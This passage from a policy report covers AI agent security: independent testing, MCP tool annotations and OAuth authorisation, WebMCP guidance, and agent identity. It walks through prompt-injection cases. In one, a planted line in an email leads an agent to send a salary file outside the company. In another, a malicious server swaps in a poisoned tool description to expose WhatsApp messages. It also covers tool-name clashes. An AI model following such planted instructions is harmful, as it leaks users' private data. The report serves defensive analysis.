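| CAISSI evaluations | NIST's CAISSI | Security, dangerous capabilities and foreign models | In some cases, such as DeepSeek | Some |
| Mjölnir | Energy Department and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Models' resistance to manipulation and data leaks | It compares models, not complete agents | Users see the results of their own tests |
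| 2025 red-teaming competition | Gray Swan, with support from UK AISI and AI laboratories | Attacks by human participants | Yes, for 13 models | The main results are, but most of the attacks are not |

Of these, the competition came closest to the common test that Anthropic wants, but it tested models and not the products that companies sell.

### Keeping the tests independent

Companies have the expertise to design good tests, but they also have an interest in the results. In the Gray Swan competition, some developers helped design the scenarios for testing their own models. Even an honest company is likely to suggest attacks it already understands and may therefore have trained against.

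A government body is not automatically neutral either. CAISI is supposed to serve as industry's main point of contact in the US government, guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure US dominance of international standards. These aims could conflict with publishing a poor result for an American product. Foreign buyers might also doubt a ranking that put American products first, even if CAISI had run the tests carefully.

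Government testing can be secretive too. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported in September 2026 that federal agencies faced a lawsuit over how little they had revealed about their testing of advanced models. The non-profit Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration later declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal leaves outsiders unable to judge how the framework works, though it doesn't prove the allegations of corruption in Hale's article.

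Independent governance would mean written rules that apply to both companies and officials. Developers could report errors in a test but couldn't see the withheld attacks in advance or stop the organisers from publishing a bad result. Their funding wouldn't depend on which products did well, and the organisers would publish their methods and declare any conflicts of interest.

Participation would still be voluntary, so a company that expected a poor result could stay away. Anyone can test an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, which CAISI assessed in 2026, but a thorough test of a hosted product is easier with the developer's help. If large buyers such as government agencies and banks required a published result before they bought an agent, developers would have a commercial reason to take part.

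## Open standards for agent tools, permissions and identity

An open protocol can build in some protection before agents reach the benchmarks that compare them, by specifying how agents request tools, present permissions and receive results. The main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. By May 2026 it had become the de facto standard for connecting AI-driven services, according to the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

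### How an agent connects to an MCP server

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one that searches a mailbox. An MCP client is the part of the agent's harness that exchanges messages with the server. Under the specification of 28 July 2026, they work together like this:

1. The client can ask which versions of the protocol and which features the server supports.
2. The client requests the list of tools, and the harness adds their descriptions to the model's input.
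3. The model chooses a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a search term.
4. The client sends the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns a result.
5. The harness adds the result to the model's input, and the model plans its next step.

In earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol, the client and server began with a handshake and could then share a session. The July revision removed both, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), so each request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The NSA had warned in May that an attacker who hijacked a session could impersonate the client.

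A similar risk remains when a server has to remember something between calls. For example, a shopping server can give the model an identifier for the user's basket to include in later calls. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that the server check the caller's permission every time it receives the identifier. If the server has no login, anyone who obtains the identifier can use the basket.

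### What a tool description contains

Every tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. The author can also add a display title, a schema for the results and annotations about how the tool behaves. A simplified entry for the Bob task might look like this:

```
name:         send_email
description:  Sends an email, with an optional attachment
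inputs:       to (text), body (text), attachment (file name)
annotations:  readOnlyHint: false
              destructiveHint: false
              openWorldHint: true
```

MCP has four yes-or-no annotations. As the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains, each has a cautious default in case the author leaves it out:

| Annotation | What it tells the client | Default | What the client might do |
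|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool only reads | No | Skip the approval prompt for a read-only tool |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether the tool can destroy something, not just add to it | Yes | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | No | Try again after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside people or systems | Yes | Treat the result as possible untrusted content |

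All four annotations are only claims by the tool's author. A server can mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files, so clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the maintainers first discussed annotations, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

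Even an accurate hint can be misleading. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so a developer could truthfully mark `send_email` as non-destructive. But if a salary file is attached and the email leaves the company, nobody can take the file back. A client that showed approval prompts only for destructive tools would send it without asking the user.

In March 2026, many MCP servers had no annotations, and no client showed annotations in approval prompts. Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, including one from GitHub and OpenAI for labelling trust and sensitivity.

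### How authorisation works

Permissions offer stronger protection than hints, because ordinary software can check them. But authorisation is optional in MCP. Servers that clients reach over the web should use OAuth 2.1, a framework that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the main steps:

1. The client sends a request without an access token (a digital pass). The server refuses it and tells the client which authorisation server to use. It should also list the scopes, or named permissions, that the client needs.
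2. The user approves the access through the authorisation server.
3. The authorisation server issues a token for use at that MCP server only.
4. The client includes the token in every request, and the MCP server checks that the token was meant for it.
5. If a later call needs more permissions, the server refuses the call and lists the scopes it requires. The client can then request a new token.

Tying each token to one server limits what a malicious server can do. If a user connected their agent to a fake weather service, the service couldn't use its token to open the user's mailbox, because the mail server would have to reject that token. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July revision also prevents clients from reusing one authorisation server's credentials at another.

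Scopes can still be too broad. A scope for sending email might cover every recipient, which would let the agent send both the sales report and the salary file. The NSA describes a real case in which users had given GitHub's MCP server blanket access, so malicious or compromised tools could read private code repositories and publish their contents in public ones.

A client that requests more access should also request the scopes it already has, so that it doesn't lose them. This avoids interrupting the user's other tasks, but a long-running agent may accumulate far more access than its current task needs.

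### Which rules are enforced

The MCP specification separates what developers must do from what they should or may do. However, MCP's own documentation, as quoted by the NSA, states that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles", so even a mandatory rule works only if someone writes software that applies it.

| Feature | Status in the specification | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
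| Tokens that work at only one server | Mandatory if the server uses OAuth | The server's software rejects other tokens |
| Scopes for each call | Recommended | The server's software refuses calls outside the scopes |
| A person who can refuse a tool call | Recommended | The harness includes an approval prompt |
| A log of tool use | Recommended | The harness or the server keeps one |
| Results in the format the server promised | Mandatory for servers; clients should check | Software can check the format, but not whether the contents are honest |
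| Cleaning of tool results | Mandatory for servers | The server's operator does it, which a malicious operator won't |
| Read-only and destructive hints | Optional | The author tells the truth |

Authorisation and approval prompts can be deterministic controls if developers build them. A client can use the hints to decide which controls to apply, but the hints are not controls themselves.

### One task from description to result

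Suppose the company in the Bob example offers its mail and files through two MCP servers. The table shows the attack from the first tool description to the last result.

| Stage | What a standard could require | What it couldn't determine |
|---|---|---|
| The harness reads the mail server's tool descriptions | A mark on tools that return outside content | Whether the descriptions are honest |
| The agent searches for Bob's email | A token with permission to read mail, and a log entry | Whether the agent needs every email it opens |
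| The mail server returns the email with the planted line | A label naming the sender and marking the text as untrusted | Whether any of the text is malicious |
| The agent asks the file server for the salary file | A token with permission to read the file, and a log entry with the file's name | Whether the user wanted this file |
| The agent tries to email the file to the outside address | An approval prompt that shows the recipient and the attachment | Whether the user will notice the problem |
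| The mail server confirms that it sent the email | A record of the result, linked to the earlier calls | Whether the confirmation is true |

MCP doesn't yet have a trust label for results. Its annotations on returned content cover the intended audience, the priority and the date of the last change. An interest group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic plans to consider whether tool annotations should also apply to results. If the mail server labelled Bob's email as untrusted, the harness could require approval for every outgoing message from then on.

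Such a provenance label would apply equally to Bob's request for the sales report and the planted request for the salary file, since both arrived in the same email. Checking the format wouldn't separate them either, because a result with a sender, a subject and a body would be valid even if the body contained an attack.

Logs could help investigators afterwards. The July revision documents a common way to attach trace identifiers to messages, so that investigators can link calls to different servers. They could then see that the agent opened the salary file just after reading Bob's email. But the NSA found that many MCP implementations kept no logs or recorded very little.

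### Tools that deceive the agent

A tool can attack an agent before the agent uses it, because the tool's description becomes part of the model's input. In a demonstration described by the NSA, researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a second, malicious server. The malicious server's tool description caused the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without the user's approval. The description was harmless at installation, but the server replaced it with a malicious version after the server's second use.

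Approval at installation doesn't protect against such changes. The NSA warns that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities or access more data without further user approval. Under the specification, a server that supports change notifications should notify subscribed clients when its list of tools changes, but the change doesn't require new consent. A malicious server might not send the notification.

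A client could save a copy of each tool's description and ask the user for approval again if the text changes. This would catch the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration, but not a change in the code behind an unchanged description. Anthropic told NIST that the danger is greatest with tools on someone else's servers. With a locally installed tool, the user can keep a fixed version and inspect it.

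Attackers can also exploit tool names. In another case from the NSA's guidance, an automatic tool lookup loaded an attacker's code because it had the same name as a legitimate tool. Under MCP, a tool's name identifies it only within its server, so two servers may both offer a tool called `search`. Clients that combine tools from several servers should add something to each tool's name to tell them apart, but they shouldn't rely on the servers' own names, which may also clash.

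*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lists the skills and plugins that extend an agent as attack routes. The paper is a version of the AI company Perplexity's submission to NIST.

The best available count of malicious tools comes from the vendor Ox Security, which examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. It found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers and 26% of the agent skills it had flagged. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 16% of the flagged servers ran code during installation or loading. None of the flagged skills did. These are shares of components that already looked suspicious, so they don't show how common malicious tools are overall.

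Ox also reports that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. This figure seems to refer to the malicious MCP servers. If so, watching for later changes would miss most of them, because there was no clean version to compare them with. However, a server on its publisher's own infrastructure can change without a new release, so the study may have missed some later changes.

Anthropic mainly proposes that trusted organisations review tools. It maintains a directory of reviewed connectors. Users can also add others, which Anthropic advises them to try in a sandbox first. It wants NIST to define what a reasonable review involves, because the industry has no shared baseline for how secure a tool should be.

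### Chrome's guidance for WebMCP

WebMCP applies a similar idea to websites. It lets a website describe its functions as tools that an agent in the browser can call, whereas an agent normally has to work out what each button or form on a page does. The W3C Community Group traces the proposal to the Microsoft Edge and Google teams, which presented it in August 2025. In June 2026, Chrome for Developers (2026) invited developers to test it in Chrome 149. The design was still subject to change in October.

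A browser agent may work on sites where the user is already logged in, so a hijacked agent could misuse that access. Google's security guidance for agent developers, on Chrome for Developers (2026), describes two main routes for attacks. A malicious site can hide instructions in its tool descriptions, or a legitimate site can return malicious text written by someone else, such as a user comment.

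The guidance recommends that developers use deterministic controls to reject overly long tool results, limit the agent to websites relevant to its task and ask the user to confirm actions where necessary. It also recommends classifiers, separate critic models and spotlighting. One form of spotlighting encodes the untrusted text in Base64 so that an attacker can't imitate the markers around it. The encoding uses about 33% more tokens, and the model may still follow a plausible request after decoding the text.

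Two parts of Google's advice to agent developers rely too much on claims about tools and instructions to the model. Google tells developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or annotations clearly indicate otherwise, but a malicious site could mark a harmful tool as read-only. MCP's rule against trusting hints from unknown servers is safer. Google also lists telling the model about untrusted-content hints as a deterministic control, even though the model may ignore what it is told.

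Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends that website developers use three hints, for untrusted content, read-only tools and consequential actions such as transferring money or booking travel. The last hint covers actions that nobody can reverse, so it would suit the email tool in the Bob example better than MCP's destructive hint. Developers can also choose which other websites may use a tool. Google suggests keeping tool descriptions under 500 characters and results under 1,500, although a planted instruction could easily fit within either limit.

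### Anthropic's case for open standards

In late 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic argues that open protocols let developers build security into shared infrastructure once, instead of patching it together for every deployment. It also wants companies to compete on the quality and safety of their agents, not on who controls the connections to other services.

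The security argument is sound for rules that every server can apply, such as checking that a token was meant for that server. But MCP still leaves much of its security to individual developers, so approval prompts and logs, for example, depend on each product. The NSA concluded that the protocol had spread faster than its security model had developed, and recommended controls beyond those in the specification.

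The argument about competition also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. The company's agents become more useful whenever another service adopts MCP, and an open protocol makes it harder for a rival that owns popular email or office software to shut them out. This doesn't make the argument wrong, since customers also benefit if they can change agents without rebuilding every connection.

The donation made MCP's governance more neutral, but Anthropic still influences it. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) names two lead maintainers who announced the July revision. The project's March post on annotations listed one of them, Den Delimarsky, as an Anthropic employee.

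### Industry groups and formal standards bodies

Anthropic told NIST that industry-led groups such as the Agentic AI Foundation can produce credible standards faster than traditional bodies. MCP gained wide support within months of its release, which Anthropic says no formal process could have matched. The company suggests that government experts join these groups as observers or advisers so they can contribute while a standard is still developing.

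Developing a standard quickly can also cause problems, however. MCP spread while authorisation was optional and many safeguards were undefined, so companies deployed servers without them. Its July revision was the largest since the launch, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, and removed sessions that existing servers relied on. The project only then adopted a formal policy of giving developers at least 12 months' notice before removing a feature. A slower process with wider consultation might have found some of these problems before so many companies depended on the protocol.

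Formal bodies may also represent a wider range of people. The named members of MCP's annotations group are mostly large companies that build both agents and servers. Their experience is valuable, but users and small website owners may want different rules. Anthropic argues that industry groups help keep important agent standards under American stewardship. Other governments could see that as a reason to prefer an international body.

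MCP already combines the two approaches. Formal standards work gives it tested methods for its most sensitive functions, but its developers haven't always waited for that work to finish. Its authorisation rules build on work by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open standards body for the internet. The method for tying a token to one server comes from a published IETF specification, but OAuth 2.1 and the preferred way for clients to identify themselves to authorisation servers were still drafts when MCP's maintainers published the July revision.

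### Identifying agents and the people they act for

A company needs to know which agent took an action and who authorised it. In the Bob example, the file server's log might show only that somebody used the user's token to open the salary file. A separate identity for the agent would let the company tell the agent's actions from the user's.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), clients should name themselves in every request, but this name is self-declared. MCP's preferred method for registering with an authorisation server is more reliable. The client uses a web address as its identity, and the authorisation server retrieves and checks a document published there. This can link the client to whoever controls the address, but it doesn't show that the user asked for a particular action.

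Delegation is harder to handle. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent with few permissions may persuade a more privileged agent to act for it, and that nobody may be able to trace who authorised the action. They list rules for delegation and privileges among the gaps in current standards. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence addresses agent identity and authorisation in a concept paper, and Anthropic welcomed the project in its submission.

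On the open web, the dispute is over what websites and their service providers should do once they can identify an agent. Anthropic wants developers to identify their agents so that website owners can distinguish them from malicious bots and choose how to treat them. It says the companies that handle traffic for many websites should not block or charge identified agents by default, because honest developers would then be worse off than those who disguise their agents. It adds that foreign developers might not identify theirs.

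Website owners have reason to want such controls, because automated visits can cost them money without bringing in customers or advertising income. A small business can't write rules for every agent, so it may hire an intermediary to make these decisions. Many owners already try to influence automated visitors by cruder means, such as the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells agents that browse the web and might have to pay the charges it opposes.

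Both sides can accept that owners should decide, so the default for owners who have made no choice matters a great deal. Blocking agents by default gives intermediaries power over which agents can use much of the web, while admitting them by default makes owners bear the costs of visits they never agreed to. A standard could let owners state their preferences and require intermediaries to follow them, but somebody would still have to choose the default for owners who state none.

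Identification also can't show whether an agent is doing what its user wants. An agent hijacked by a planted instruction would present the same valid identity as before. The website might still accept its request, but the site's owner would know which developer to contact afterwards.
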